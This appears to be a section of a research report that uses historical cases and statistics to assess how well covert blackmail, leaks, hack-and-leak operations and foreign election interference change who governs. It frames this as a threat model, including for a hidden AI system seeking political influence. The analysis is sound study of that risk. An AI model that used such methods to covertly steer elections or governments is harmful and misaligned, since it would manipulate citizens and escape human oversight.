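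Montesinos ordered the channels to play the story down. But he had never bribed Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and it showed the video repeatedly. Activists put up large screens in the streets so others could watch, and the bribed channels soon showed it too. Two days after the first broadcast, Fujimori announced that he would shut down the SIN and call new elections in which he would not run, according to Fox News' *Timeline*. The armed forces stayed silent until 21 September. Many Peruvians feared a coup, and Fujimori visited army headquarters in the middle of the night, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Fujimori may be on his way out, but is his adviser?* reported. No coup followed, Montesinos fled the country, and in November Fujimori resigned from a hotel in Tokyo.

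The video came at a bad time for the government. People had already protested against the blatant rigging of that year's election, and economic growth had averaged only 1.2% a year since 1998. This fits the prediction that rulers who rely on a reputation for competence are most vulnerable in a slump, if some independent media survive. McMillan and Zoido say that film was much harder to deny than the newspaper allegations Peruvians had read for years. They also note that Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, stayed in power after similar recordings emerged in the same year. One difference is that Peru's rulers turned on each other. Fujimori threatened to fire Montesinos, who answered that he could "set the prairie on fire" with his other tapes.

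Montesinos had control, or at least a large share of it, for about ten years. He got it by finding a president who needed him and by relying on the army and the intelligence service, without removing or installing a leader.

### Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover held power much longer than Montesinos but controlled much less. He ran the FBI for 48 years, until his death in 1972, and kept files in his office on politicians' private lives. Time's *The FBI* presents the files as one reason no president dared to remove him. His popularity with the public was another, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

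Some uses of the files are documented. In the mid-1960s, when a Senate subcommittee considered investigating the FBI's electronic eavesdropping, agents compiled special memoranda on all six members. In 1960, a civil rights council in Knoxville, Tennessee, called for an investigation of the FBI and other agencies for racial discrimination. Time reported that the bureau ran checks on all eleven council members and told the attorney general that one had sent flowers and love notes to a woman other than his wife.

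The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. went further and failed. In 1964 the bureau anonymously sent King a recording from its hidden microphones, with a letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. King carried on, and journalists didn't publish the damaging material that officials offered them about him.

Explicit blackmail of politicians is harder to document. The Washington Times (2022) repeats the account of Roy Elson, a Senate aide, who said that one of Hoover's deputies hinted at compromising photographs. When Elson told him to bring them, the deputy said it was a joke. The article also claims that the files existed solely for blackmail, and cites a 1958 report to Hoover about the affairs of a congressman's wife. That report is good evidence that the FBI collected such material, but not that anyone used it. Hoover may not have needed to make threats. A senator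 who suspected that a file existed had a reason to leave the FBI alone, and that kind of influence leaves no documents.

Hoover achieved none of the four outcomes. He kept his job and protected his agency, but voters and parties went on choosing presidents without him. His influence depended on the FBI's agents and wiretaps and on his personal control of the information they gathered, and it ended when he died.

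### Two missing votes in Bonn

Two legislators were enough to decide who governed West Germany in 1972. The country's parliament, the Bundestag, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote. Chancellor Willy Brandt's coalition had been losing members over his treaties with the Soviet bloc, and opposition leader Rainer Barzel needed 249 votes to replace him. Barzel's group had 246 members, and three deputies from the coalition's side had promised to join them. On 27 April he got 247 votes. If those three kept their word, at least two of his own members had not voted for him, as Grau points out in *Auf der Suche nach den fehlenden Stimmen 1972*.

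East Germany wanted Brandt to stay in office because it was relying on his treaties to gain international recognition. Markus Wolf, who ran foreign intelligence for the Stasi, the East German secret police, later wrote that he had provided 50,000 marks to buy the vote of Julius Steiner, a Christian Democrat who was already selling information to the Stasi. The evidence is weaker for Leo Wagner, from the Bavarian sister party of Barzel's Christian Democrats. Münkel (2013), in *Kampagnen, Spione, geheime Kanäle*, thinks the Stasi probably approached him through a journalist who worked for it. Willy Brandt Biography's *Dare more democracy* treats payments to two deputies as fact, and Kopp, a former East German intelligence officer, bought the second vote, according to the publisher of his memoir, *Der Desinformant*. But Grau finds no clear proof that Wagner took a bribe.

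The votes were cheap, considering what depended on them. McMillan and Zoido's reasoning suggests that no particular deputy could demand a fortune because the two decisive votes could come from any of Barzel's 246 members. The hard part was knowing whom to ask. Only two days passed between the motion and the vote, which was too little time to start looking for corruptible legislators, and Münkel infers that the Stasi approached only people with whom it already had some connection.

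The result served East Germany well. The Bundestag ratified the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in May, and Brandt's party won its best ever result in November. In 1973, 47 countries recognised East Germany. But the Stasi then accidentally brought Brandt down. West German police arrested Günter Guillaume, a Stasi agent on Brandt's staff, in April 1974, and Brandt resigned in May. Wolf complained in his diary that after years of plotting against Brandt, his service had provided the means to bring him down just when it wanted him to stay in office.

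Of these cases, this one comes closest to power without force. The Stasi could imprison people at home, but in Bonn it had only money and contacts, and West Germany's own institutions put the result into effect. Its achievement was correspondingly limited. It prevented the removal of a chancellor it preferred and kept him in office for two more years, but it could not give him orders.

### Guatemala, 1954

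In Guatemala the CIA used a radio station and about 480 armed exiles to remove President Jacobo Árbenz and install its chosen successor, an exiled colonel named Carlos Castillo Armas. Árbenz had taken land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm, and the Eisenhower administration feared communist influence over him. The CIA armed the exiles, and Castillo Armas led them.

From 1 May 1954, a station called the Voice of Liberation claimed to be broadcasting from a rebel camp in the Guatemalan jungle. Its staff were outside the country and had recorded many of the programmes in Miami. When the rebels crossed the border in June, the station reported large columns of troops that didn't exist. By then, President Árbenz trusted his pilots so little that he kept his air force on the ground.

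The actual invasion went badly. At Gualán about 30 soldiers defeated a rebel force of 122, and at Puerto Barrios police and armed dock workers drove off another rebel force. But the officers Árbenz had sent to crush the invasion refused to fight, and the army made him resign on 27 June.

Fear of a real invasion by the United States was probably the main cause of the government's fall. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed Guatemalan officers for the book *Shattered Hope*, concluded that they expected American troops to follow if they beat Castillo Armas. Nick Cullather, who wrote the CIA's internal history of the operation, also attributed the fall to the army and thought the radio broadcasts contributed little. The officers had reason to be afraid, because the US Navy was stopping ships bound for Guatemala and Washington was arming Guatemala's neighbours. Without a great power behind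 them, the same broadcasts would presumably have sounded like a bluff once the first rebel columns lost.

Even then, the army did not choose Castillo Armas. The first officer to take over promised to keep fighting him, and he came to power in July only after American pressure and several changes of junta. Castillo Armas governed for three years with American aid and the army's support, until one of his guards shot him dead in 1957.

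### The cases nobody has found

Montesinos's methods became public because his bookkeeper took a tape, and the Stasi's because East Germany collapsed. Hoover's files came out after his death. A blackmailer who is still in control, with loyal staff and a functioning state, would not appear among these cases.

The Bonn case gives some idea of how well such an operation can stay hidden. In 1973 Steiner confessed to taking money, but he named Brandt's party as the source. A parliamentary committee then met 49 times and heard 50 witnesses. It knew that Steiner had worked for East German intelligence, but Grau reports that its members agreed they could find no connection between that work and his vote. The Stasi's role emerged only after 1990, and most of its foreign intelligence files have not survived.

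Much of the evidence is unavailable in other cases too. Peru's Congress holds more than 1,600 of Montesinos's videos, but only a fraction are public. In 1975 the FBI had to investigate what had happened to the files from Hoover's office, and it sent the results to the Senate's Church Committee. Unnamed sources quoted in Time's *FBI* said a truck had taken the most sensitive papers to a club in West Virginia, where someone burned them in the fireplace.

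Failed operations also go unnoticed. In 1959 the Stasi arrested Georg Angerer, a Leipzig typesetter who had met Brandt in exile in Norway, hoping to prove that Brandt had worked with the Gestapo. Münkel lists interrogations on 35 different days. Angerer eventually wrote a 54-page denunciation, but it did not contain the accusation the Stasi wanted. The planned press conference never took place, and ten years later Brandt became chancellor. Hardly anyone would know about the attempt if the files had not survived.

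These gaps can make the success rate look higher or lower than it is. Suppose that 10 out of 100 attempts at secret control succeed. If half of the successes and one in thirty of the failures become known, the record will contain five successes and three failures, a success rate of 63%. If instead one in ten of the successes and one in three of the failures become known, it will contain one success and thirty failures, a rate of 3%. Statistical studies of covert regime change can at least start from a list of attempts, but no such list exists for blackmail.

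The famous cases also don't show whether an actor needs a security service, because every one of them involved a state agency with money, staff and legal powers. Perhaps nobody can gain this kind of control without one, or perhaps private actors have done it without being discovered. State agencies keep archives that historians can eventually open, but a private blackmailer who controlled a minister for twenty years might leave no evidence.

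## Case studies of leaks that did and did not change who governs

Published leaks are easier to study than blackmail because a leaker wants the public to notice. The Thai recording is the clearest recent case of a leak that led to the removal of a head of government, and almost every step from the phone call to the court's ruling was public.

### How a phone call removed a Thai prime minister

Paetongtarn and Hun Sen spoke on 15 June 2025, eighteen days after a Cambodian died in a clash with Thai troops on the disputed border. Their families were close, and she called him "uncle". According to Thai PBS World's *Leaked call triggers political fallout for Paetongtarn*, she asked him not to listen to people on the opposing side, who she said included the Thai army's commander in the border region.

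The recording became public on 18 June. According to StratNews Global, Hun Sen said that he had shared it with 80 politicians and that one of them had leaked it. He then posted all 17 minutes on Facebook. Within hours Bhumjaithai, the largest of Paetongtarn's coalition partners, said it would leave the government. UNB notes that Bhumjaithai had already fallen out with her party, Pheu Thai, over a reported reshuffle, so the recording may mostly have given it an opportunity to leave.

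Paetongtarn apologised the next day, and 36 senators from a group close to Bhumjaithai announced a petition to remove her. Khaosod English's *Paetongtarn Removed from Office Over Leaked Hun Sen Call* (2025) reports that the Senate's president sent the petition to the Constitutional Court on 20 June and that the judges agreed unanimously to hear it, then voted 7–2 on 1 July to suspend her and 6–3 on 29 August to dismiss her.

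According to Sexton and Kapoor, the judges accepted that she had the required integrity but ruled that she had put personal interest above the national interest and lost the public's trust. She had signed nothing and given away no territory. This fits the prediction that the gravity of a revelation is a weak guide to whether a leader falls and that early defections by insiders are a better one.

The defectors also had something to gain. Bhumjaithai deprived Paetongtarn of her comfortable majority, senators aligned with it started the court case, and its leader, Anutin, replaced her as prime minister. Fulcrum's *Thai-Cambodian tensions* suggests that Hun Sen wanted to widen the rift between Pheu Thai and the army. He supplied the pretext, but people in Bangkok did everything after that for their own reasons.

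### Who governed next, and what Hun Sen gained

Pheu Thai expected to keep the premiership. It had a third candidate ready, the former justice minister Chaikasem Nitisiri, and insisted that its coalition was solid. Instead, the progressive People's Party agreed to let Anutin, a conservative, govern, even though it wanted to weaken Thailand's conservative establishment and his party, Bhumjaithai, was only the third-largest in parliament. In return, he had to dissolve parliament within four months and start the process of constitutional reform (Lohatepanont, 2026, *Why Bhumjaithai won*).

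On 9 September the Supreme Court ordered Paetongtarn's father, Thaksin Shinawatra, to serve a year in prison, according to International IDEA's *Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra dismissed by Constitutional Court* (2025).

Anutin used the office to his advantage. He reshuffled senior officials in the interior ministry, which helped Bhumjaithai in the provinces. He also revived a popular subsidy for household purchases and attracted more than 60 sitting MPs from other parties. In mid-December, during renewed fighting with Cambodia, he called a snap election. Analysts told Reuters that he seemed to have timed it to benefit from nationalist feeling, according to The Star's *Thailand PM Anutin consolidates power with dominating election win* (2026).

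On 8 February 2026 Bhumjaithai won a projected 193 of the 500 seats, and the People's Party came second with 114. Lohatepanont thinks that Anutin gained from presenting himself as the leader Cambodia would fear most, and that the phone call was still hurting Pheu Thai. Pheu Thai then agreed to join Anutin's coalition (Arab News, *Thailand's Pheu Thai Party to join Bhumjaithai Party-led coalition, PM Anutin says*, 2026), and parliament re-elected him in March. If power counts as lasting once it survives a first serious attempt to undo it, the leak gave lasting power to Anutin rather than to the leaker.

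Five days of fighting on the border in July 2025 killed more than 40 people and displaced around 300,000. A peace accord signed in October broke down within weeks, and the December fighting ended with a new ceasefire on the 27th. Cambodia seems to have lost land. In February 2026 its prime minister, Hun Sen's son Hun Manet, said that Thai troops were holding positions beyond even the line Thailand claims. Thailand denies occupying Cambodian territory, according to DVB's *Cambodia says Thailand is occupying territory after Trump-brokered ceasefire* (2026). Utusan Malaysia's *Kemboja desak rundingan penanda sempadan dengan Thailand* (2026) reported that nine months later Hun Manet was still asking Thailand to resume surveying the border.

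Tension had already been rising for weeks, so blaming the war on the leak would go too far. But the leak removed a prime minister who wanted to settle the dispute with Hun Sen privately, and her successor had strong electoral reasons to avoid doing so.

Hun Sen's gains from the leak were at home. Rattanasengchanh argues in *Thai-Cambodian Border Clashes Help Revive Hun Sen's Power* that the conflict put him back at the centre of Cambodian politics and distracted people from the weak economy and the country's scam centres. If he wanted that, he may count the whole affair as a success. A column in The Diplomat (2025) made a weaker case in the first days after the leak. It argued that the leak greatly strengthened Cambodia's position by throwing Thai politics into confusion just as Cambodia was taking its border claims to the International Court of Justice, but that view has not held up well.

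He also seems to have tried blackmail. After the call, he published photographs of the lavish rooms in his mansion where Thaksin and Paetongtarn had stayed. Rattanasengchanh cites an analyst who took this as a signal that he had plenty more. Any such threat lost most of its force once the family was out of power, so by helping to remove them, Hun Sen made the rest of his material less valuable.

### Two governments that fell and one that survived

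The 2019 Ibiza affair in Austria also began with a recording and a coalition partner who withdrew. In July 2017 Heinz-Christian Strache, leader of the far-right Freedom Party, spent an evening in a villa on Ibiza with a woman posing as the niece of a Russian oligarch. Hidden cameras filmed him suggesting that she buy Austria's biggest tabloid, use it to support his party, and get public contracts in return. He became vice-chancellor five months later.

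The German publications Süddeutsche Zeitung and Der Spiegel released extracts on 17 May 2019, nine days before a European Parliament election. Strache resigned the next day, and Chancellor Sebastian Kurz ended the coalition. Kurz hoped to stay in office until a new election, but on 27 May the Freedom Party retaliated by joining the Social Democrats in voting out his government. A senior judge, Brigitte Bierlein, then led a caretaker cabinet.

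Kurz had not appeared in the video, and in the September 2019 election his party rose from 31.5% to 37.5%, while the Freedom Party fell from 26% to 16%. By January 2020 he was chancellor again. Investigations that grew out of the affair later uncovered chat messages that forced him to resign in 2021. In 2024 the Freedom Party came first in a national election. Nobody filming the video in 2017 could have planned this sequence.

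A private investigator and a lawyer arranged the filming. Long-term secret control may need a security service, but a few private individuals brought down the Austrian government with only a rented house and a convincing impostor.

The leaker in Iceland's case did not have the country in mind. An anonymous source gave Süddeutsche Zeitung 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The newspaper shared the files with reporters around the world, who found that Iceland's prime minister, Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, and his wife had owned a company with claims on the country's failed banks. He had sold her his half for one dollar on the last day of 2009, and his government had since been settling with those banks' creditors.

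Before publication, reporters asked Gunnlaugsson about the company on camera, and he walked out of the interview, a reaction viewers could understand without knowing anything about offshore finance. The footage aired on 3 April 2016, thousands of people protested outside parliament the next day, and on 5 April he agreed to step aside. His party's deputy leader took over, and the coalition stayed in power until an early election in October. Bjarni Benediktsson, who became prime minister in January 2017, was also in the Panama Papers.

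The files also named Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri, and Ukraine's, Petro Poroshenko, but both served out their terms. The files came from one source and appeared on the same day, so differences in the leaker's skill can't explain the different outcomes. Presidents with fixed terms are harder to dismiss than prime ministers, and the files revealed different things in each country.

Turkey's recordings described far worse conduct than Thailand's. On 17 December 2013, police detained dozens of people, including three ministers' sons and the head of a state bank, who had $4.5 million in shoeboxes at home. The three ministers resigned, and one of them, the environment minister, told Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to resign as well. Recordings then spread online. In the most damaging, posted in February 2014, a man who sounds like Erdoğan tells his son to get large sums of cash out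 of the house.

Erdoğan called the recording a fabrication and blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States whose movement had many members in the Turkish police and judiciary. The government reassigned thousands of police officers and replaced the prosecutors. In the last ten days before local elections, it blocked Twitter and then YouTube. Erdoğan's party won the elections with about 43% of the vote, and in August he won the presidency with almost 52%.

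Hardly anyone followed the environment minister, although an early public defector like him should be dangerous in a coordination game. Erdoğan's party governed alone, so no coalition partner could bring him down by leaving, and he could remove the officials investigating him. By blaming Gülen, he also gave his supporters a reason to treat the recordings as an attack on themselves, whatever they thought of the money.

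### Three hacked election campaigns

The operations against Hillary Clinton in 2016, Emmanuel Macron in 2017 and Donald Trump in 2024 all relied on stolen campaign files, and only Clinton lost her election. Governments have blamed Russia for the first two operations and Iran for the third.

Leakers had the most time before the vote in the 2016 US presidential election. On 22 July, three days before the Democratic convention, WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 Democratic National Committee emails. They showed staff favouring Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and the committee's chair resigned. On 7 October, WikiLeaks began releasing the emails of John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman. The first batch came out within an hour of the release of a recording in which Trump boasted of groping women, and WikiLeaks kept publishing new batches until the election.

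The emails included material reporters wanted, such as extracts from Clinton's paid speeches to banks, which she had refused to release. Newspapers covered them heavily. Trump won by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so even a small effect could have decided the election, but so could many other factors. *The Simulation of Scandal* says the operation's exact impact is hard to determine because the candidates were controversial, the media were polarised and the country was already divided. Russia's government got the president it preferred but did not gain control of him, and in August 2017 he reluctantly signed new sanctions against it.

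The hackers who leaked files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign left little time for the leak to affect the 2017 French presidential election. About nine gigabytes of files appeared online on the evening of Friday 5 May, shortly before a legal ban on campaigning began at midnight, and France voted on the Sunday. Most of the emails were dull, and the electoral commission asked the media not to report the contents. Le Monde said it would not publish them before the vote.

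Macron's staff had also prepared for phishing by feeding the attackers fake accounts and documents to waste their time. When the files came out, the campaign could say that some were forged, and nobody could check quickly enough to show which. Macron won by 66% to 34%.

*When to Drop a Bombshell* would predict a release this late from a sender with poor material, but the hackers may just have run out of time.

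In July 2024 someone using the name "Robert" and an AOL email address began sending Politico internal documents from the Trump campaign. They included a 271-page vetting file on JD Vance, Trump's running mate, compiled largely from public information. The New York Times and The Washington Post received material too, but none of the three published the documents. On 10 August the campaign announced that it had been hacked and blamed Iran, and most coverage was about the hack. The journalist Ken Klippenstein published the file in late September, but few voters are likely to have noticed. The social network X suspended his account and blocked links to the file.

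Editors may have turned down the Vance file because the 2016 election made them more wary of publishing leaks. But the file was also much less interesting than Clinton's speeches, so they gave up very little by not publishing it. Nobody has tested what they would do if a hostile government sent them evidence of a real scandal.

An AI system that could read nine gigabytes in an hour would fix one of the mistakes of the 2017 Macron leak, because it could pick out any important emails for reporters. The leak would still have to contain such emails, and reporters would still need time to check them.

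### Hungary in 2026

The Hungarian campaign was a test of both leaks and AI-made propaganda, on opposite sides. Viktor Orbán, who had governed for sixteen years, faced Péter Magyar, a former member of his political circle who now led the Tisza party.

In March The Washington Post reported that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had been phoning his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, during breaks in European Union meetings. Szijjártó called the story fake news. Then reporters got hold of the calls:

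- On 31 March, twelve days before the vote, Cieśla, Gielewska and colleagues (2026), in *Kremlin Hotline*, published the first recordings. In one, Lavrov reminds Szijjártó that he had promised to help get an oligarch's sister off the EU's sanctions list. Seven months after that call, the EU removed her.
- On 8 April, four days before the vote, the same group of news outlets released a second batch. Szijjártó offers to send Lavrov an EU document through the Hungarian embassy in Moscow.
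- On 23 June, more than two months after the vote, Panyi (2026), in *As Wagner Marched Toward Moscow, Szijjártó Offered Help. Lavrov Laughed*, published a 2023 call in which Szijjártó offers Lavrov personal help during a mercenary revolt in Russia. This one cannot have influenced the election.

The best-known exchange may have done little to help Russia. A senior EU official was "99 percent" certain that the document Szijjártó offered was already on public websites, according to Telex's *Lavrov to Szijjártó* (2026). A Western intelligence chief suggested that Lavrov was only testing how far Szijjártó would go. But a minister's promise to send papers to Moscow is easier for the public to understand than most sanctions policy.

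The recordings reportedly came from unnamed European intelligence services, which shared them with journalists (XpatLoop, *New Szijjártó–Lavrov Leaks Fuel Tensions Days Ahead of Hungary's Election*, 2026). Szijjártó tried to make the surveillance the scandal by accusing foreign spies of tapping his phone to influence the election, but he also said the calls revealed nothing he hadn't said publicly (XpatLoop, *FM Leaked Calls Scandal*, 2026). He thereby more or less conceded that the recordings were real. Reuters could not independently verify the audio, though Lithuania's former foreign minister confirmed one of the exchanges that Szijjártó had described to Lavrov.

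Meanwhile, Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies filled the campaign with AI-generated videos. In one from January, a Hungarian soldier is executed in a war while his daughter waits at home. In another, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, phones Magyar. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) calls generative AI the campaign's most striking novelty and says the group behind the phone-call video reached millions of views. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* reported that Orbán shared that video himself, commenting that it was only the work of AI for now but could become reality after 12 April.

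Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, and Fidesz fell from 135 to 52, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by D-Hub, which works with democracy campaigners. Stefánia Kapronczay, Nóra Schultz and Máté Varga contributed to the report, which lists Orbán's use of AI as a flop.

### Why Orbán lost

The economy is the simplest explanation for Péter Magyar's victory. Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory* (2026) summarises a discussion the day after the vote, in which Wojciech Przybylski said polling showed voters cared most about inflation, healthcare and public services. András Simor said growth and investment were in a chronic crisis that would take five to ten years to fix.

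But Hungarians had been unhappy before and still re-elected Orbán. *Breaking the Spell* puts more weight on Magyar himself. He visited more than 700 towns and villages, and Tisza built over 2,500 local groups. He also told former Fidesz voters that the party had betrayed them, so they didn't have to apologise for supporting it. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, likewise credits Magyar's rural campaign and voters' anger at corruption.

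*Breaking the Spell* also describes a change in expectations that fits Kuran's account. For years, even dissatisfied Hungarians had assumed that Orbán would win. By 2025 more of them expected a Tisza victory, so a vote for the opposition no longer looked wasted.

A third group of explanations concerns Orbán's own information system. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* calls his government an informational autocracy and includes a chapter on how Fidesz misled itself. Social Europe's *Orbán's propaganda machine lost because Fidesz believed its own story* argues that much of the governing camp came to believe its own claim that victory was inevitable. The leaks do play a part here, because they let Magyar present Orbán's talk of peace as dependence on Russia and turn the issue of national sovereignty against him.

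The recordings can't have created Magyar's lead. Orbán was already about 20 points behind when the scandal broke, according to VSquare, and Tisza finished 18.6 points ahead. Polls aren't accurate enough to rule out an effect of a few points, and the recordings may have ended Orbán's last chance to recover. Still, Tisza would probably have won without the scandal. CEPS (2026) lists the recordings as one of several scandals that hit a government already behind at the start of the year.

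The AI videos are also weak evidence of what more capable AI could do. They were crude, many viewers knew how Fidesz had made them, and they repeated a message about war that voters had heard for years. Magyar's supporters turned some of them into jokes. An interviewee in Global Voices' *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (2026) thinks Fidesz made a mistake in using them. EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election* predicts that other parties will copy the tactics anyway. The campaign shows that a government with friendly media, plenty of money and AI-made content can still lose badly when voters are tired of it.

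### When the hack becomes the story

Szijjártó, with his complaint about wiretapping, and the Trump campaign, with its announcement in 2024, both tried to shift attention from what was leaked to how it was obtained. In *The Simulation of Scandal*, Shires describes a hack-and-leak operation as a struggle over two roles, for which he uses the Arabic words *kāshif* (revealer) and *makshūf* (revealed). The leaker starts as the revealer, but if the target can get people to talk about the break-in instead, the roles switch and the leaker's secrets become the scandal.

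For each of his four US cases, Shires collected up to 50 Google results and judged from the headlines whether the articles were mainly about the hack or about the leaked material.

- Yusuf Al-Otaiba was the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates. Most articles were about the contents of his emails, which covered his lobbying and his private life.
- Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had his messages to a girlfriend published by a tabloid. Most articles were about the suspected hack.
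- For Elliott Broidy, a Republican lobbyist, and Farhad Azima, an aviation businessman, the articles were split roughly evenly.

To explain the difference, Shires gives more weight to the leaker's cover identity and the target's response. The kind of scandal doesn't explain it, since the Al-Otaiba and Bezos leaks both involved sex. The people who leaked Al-Otaiba's and Broidy's emails posed as activists, under the names GlobalLeaks and L.A. Confidential, and the contents of those two leaks got the most coverage. Even an implausible cover identity may be enough to keep reporters focused on the documents.

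Al-Otaiba mostly played down what his emails showed. Bezos published the embarrassing details himself, accused the tabloid of blackmail and paid for a technical investigation, which gave reporters a better story. Broidy and Azima sued. The amount of material also matters, because a leaker can release thousands of emails in stages, while a few texts and photos soon run out.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and one person's reading of headlines is a rough measure. The leaks' consequences were also modest. Al-Otaiba and Broidy soon returned to their usual political circles. A British judge relied on Azima's leaked emails in ordering him to pay $4 million. A Wall Street Journal reporter lost his job over his dealings with Azima, though the reporter may not have been a target.

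The framework does help explain the larger cases. Hun Sen had taken part in the call he released, so Paetongtarn had no hack to expose and could only complain about broken trust. In 2024 the Trump campaign announced that it had been hacked before anyone had published the files. Szijjártó attacked the wiretappers after the public had heard his voice, when it was probably too late to shift attention to the wiretapping.

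### One hacker group, several countries

In 2022 a hacker group calling itself Guacamaya released about ten terabytes of files from military and police agencies in Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Mexico and Peru. The leaker was the same in each country and the material was similar, so the differences in reaction are informative.

Six of the ten terabytes came from Mexico's defence ministry, according to AS/COA's *LatAm in Focus*, and Mexico saw the most revelations. They included President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's health problems, which he confirmed. The leak made headlines for weeks, according to CyberScoop. López Obrador said his opponents had failed to use the files against him. Indeed, he served out his term, and his party's candidate won the next election.

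*Hack-and-leak operations in Latin America* (Liemann Escobar and Barr, 2024) measures the leaks' impact in Mexico and Colombia by media coverage, and revises an earlier framework by Shires to explain the difference between the two countries. The difference probably arose partly because Mexico had much more material, a story about the president's heart and health that needed no military expertise, and a president who talked about the leak at press conferences. In The Record's *Guacamaya leaks spark debate about militarization, spyware, but no accountability*, experts say that the effects depended on how each country's press handled the documents.

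Journalists can also learn from one leak how to handle the next. According to GIJN, when Guacamaya later offered more than five terabytes of data from Colombia's attorney general's office, reporters chose to work together because they had seen Mexican outlets compete over an earlier leak.

The clearest personal consequence was in Chile, where the general who headed the joint chiefs of staff stepped down. That counts as disruption, the lowest of the four outcomes. Guacamaya had released far more material about these countries than Hun Sen did about Thailand, but nobody had picked out a short excerpt that a rival party could use, comparable to Hun Sen's 17-minute recording.

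### Seven conditions compared

The table marks each leak that affected a national leader or a candidate for high office. In elections, the electorate is the body that can remove the leader or keep a candidate out.

| Leak | Authentic | New | Easily grasped | Reported by trusted media | Well timed | Body able and willing | Alternative ready | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Prime minister removed |
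| Austria 2019 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | Government fell, chancellor returned |
| Iceland 2016 | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | Prime minister replaced by deputy |
| Turkey 2013–14 | disputed | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | no | Leader survived |
| Mexico 2022 | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | no | no | Leader survived |
| Clinton 2016 | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | Candidate lost, cause disputed |
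| Macron 2017 | partly | no | no | no | no | no | yes | Candidate won |
| Trump 2024 | yes | partly | no | no | yes | no | yes | Candidate won |
| Hungary 2026 | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Leader lost, already far behind |

The column for a body able and willing to act matches every outcome, but much of it was filled in with hindsight, because nobody can be sure that a court or a coalition partner is willing to act until it does. An observer could have known in advance which leaders depended on partners. The prime ministers of Thailand, Austria and Iceland all led coalitions, while Erdoğan's party governed alone and López Obrador's dominated congress. A leaker who wanted to remove a leader would have a better chance with one whose allies could leave without losing much themselves.

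These are also famous cases, remembered because something dramatic happened or because the target was important. The table leaves out documents that a newspaper received and found boring, and ministers who quietly resigned before anything came out. Few people would list Guacamaya's files from Peru and El Salvador. Counting the falls in the table would therefore greatly overstate how often an ordinary leak succeeds, and a leaker can't know beforehand whether its leak is an ordinary one.

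## Statistical studies of leaks, scandals and covert interference

Researchers can avoid relying on famous leaks by collecting every comparable case or by randomly choosing who receives damaging information. No study measures how often a secret campaign without soldiers puts its own candidate in charge of a country, which is the main question here, but several put an upper limit on the usual effect.

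### What foreign help is worth in an election

In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), the political scientist Dov Levin counted American and Soviet or Russian attempts to help one side win another country's election. He examined 938 competitive national elections in 148 countries between 1946 and 2000. He classed an election as competitive if several parties or candidates took part and the winner got less than 75% of the vote. The two powers intervened 117 times, in about one election in nine. A later count, mentioned in HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*, puts the total at more than 180 interventions since the Second World War.

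Levin counted an act as an intervention if it was deliberate, aimed to help or hurt one side in a particular election, and carried a significant cost, or the risk of one, for either country. Secret campaign funding and public threats to cut off aid both qualified. He classified an intervention as covert if the average voter didn't know about it or didn't connect it with the election. Nearly two-thirds were covert.

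Secret operations that failed could easily be missing from such a list. Levin chose these two powers because their secrets have come out unusually often. Congressional committees investigated the CIA, and a defector smuggled summaries of Soviet intelligence files to the West. Neither government controlled what these sources revealed, and the sources do include failures, such as Soviet help for Indira Gandhi's Congress party in India's 1977 election.

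Levin then predicted the governing party's vote share from its previous result, economic growth, the number of parties and other factors, and estimated how much intervention changed it. Levin had enough data to do this for 698 elections. The plausible range for each gain in the table is the estimate plus or minus roughly two standard errors.

| Help from a great power | Average gain in vote share (points) | Standard error | Largest margin this could reverse (points) |
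|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.19 | 1.23 | 6.4 |
| Open only | 5.42 | 2.28 | 10.8 |
| Secret only | 2.26 | 1.43 | 4.5 |

The estimate for secret help is compatible with no effect. It is statistically significant in some other versions of the analysis, including one that compares only similar elections and puts the gain at about 3 points. Open help may work better, as Levin concludes, but if the two estimates are independent, the gap of about 3.2 points between them has a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be chance.

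There are good reasons to expect a gap, though. A great power that acts openly can make promises and threats to the whole electorate, while a secret operation has to stay small enough to deny. In 2000, the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions on Yugoslavia if Slobodan Milošević lost power. In an interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute, Levin discussed President Trump's open effort to sway an election in Argentina, which resembles the tactic Levin calls "vote with us, or else". Secret help may also go to harder cases, because local politicians ask for secrecy when they expect voters to resent foreigners. A hidden AI system could not make open promises or threats without revealing itself.

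It would also need a local partner. Levin finds that great powers intervene only when a significant politician or party agrees to cooperate, and that they usually can't create a major party from nothing. According to IERES's *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, which summarises his later book, interventions usually fail or backfire in a country's founding election.

Levin's *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* lists the release of true or false damaging information under "dirty tricks", alongside money, threats and aid. The average covers all of these methods, so these figures don't isolate the effect of leaks.

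### How many elections a few points can change

In a two-party race, every point of vote share that one side gains is a point that the other side loses. Suppose the winner would have had W% and the loser L%. If s points move from the winner to the loser, the new margin is

(W − s) − (L + s) = (W − L) − 2s.

If the helped side takes s points from its main rival, the result changes only if the original margin was smaller than 2s. With Levin's average of 3.19 points, help could reverse a margin of up to about 6.4 points, enough to overturn a 53–47 result but not a 54–46 one. If the votes come from small parties instead, the limit falls to s, or 3.19 points.

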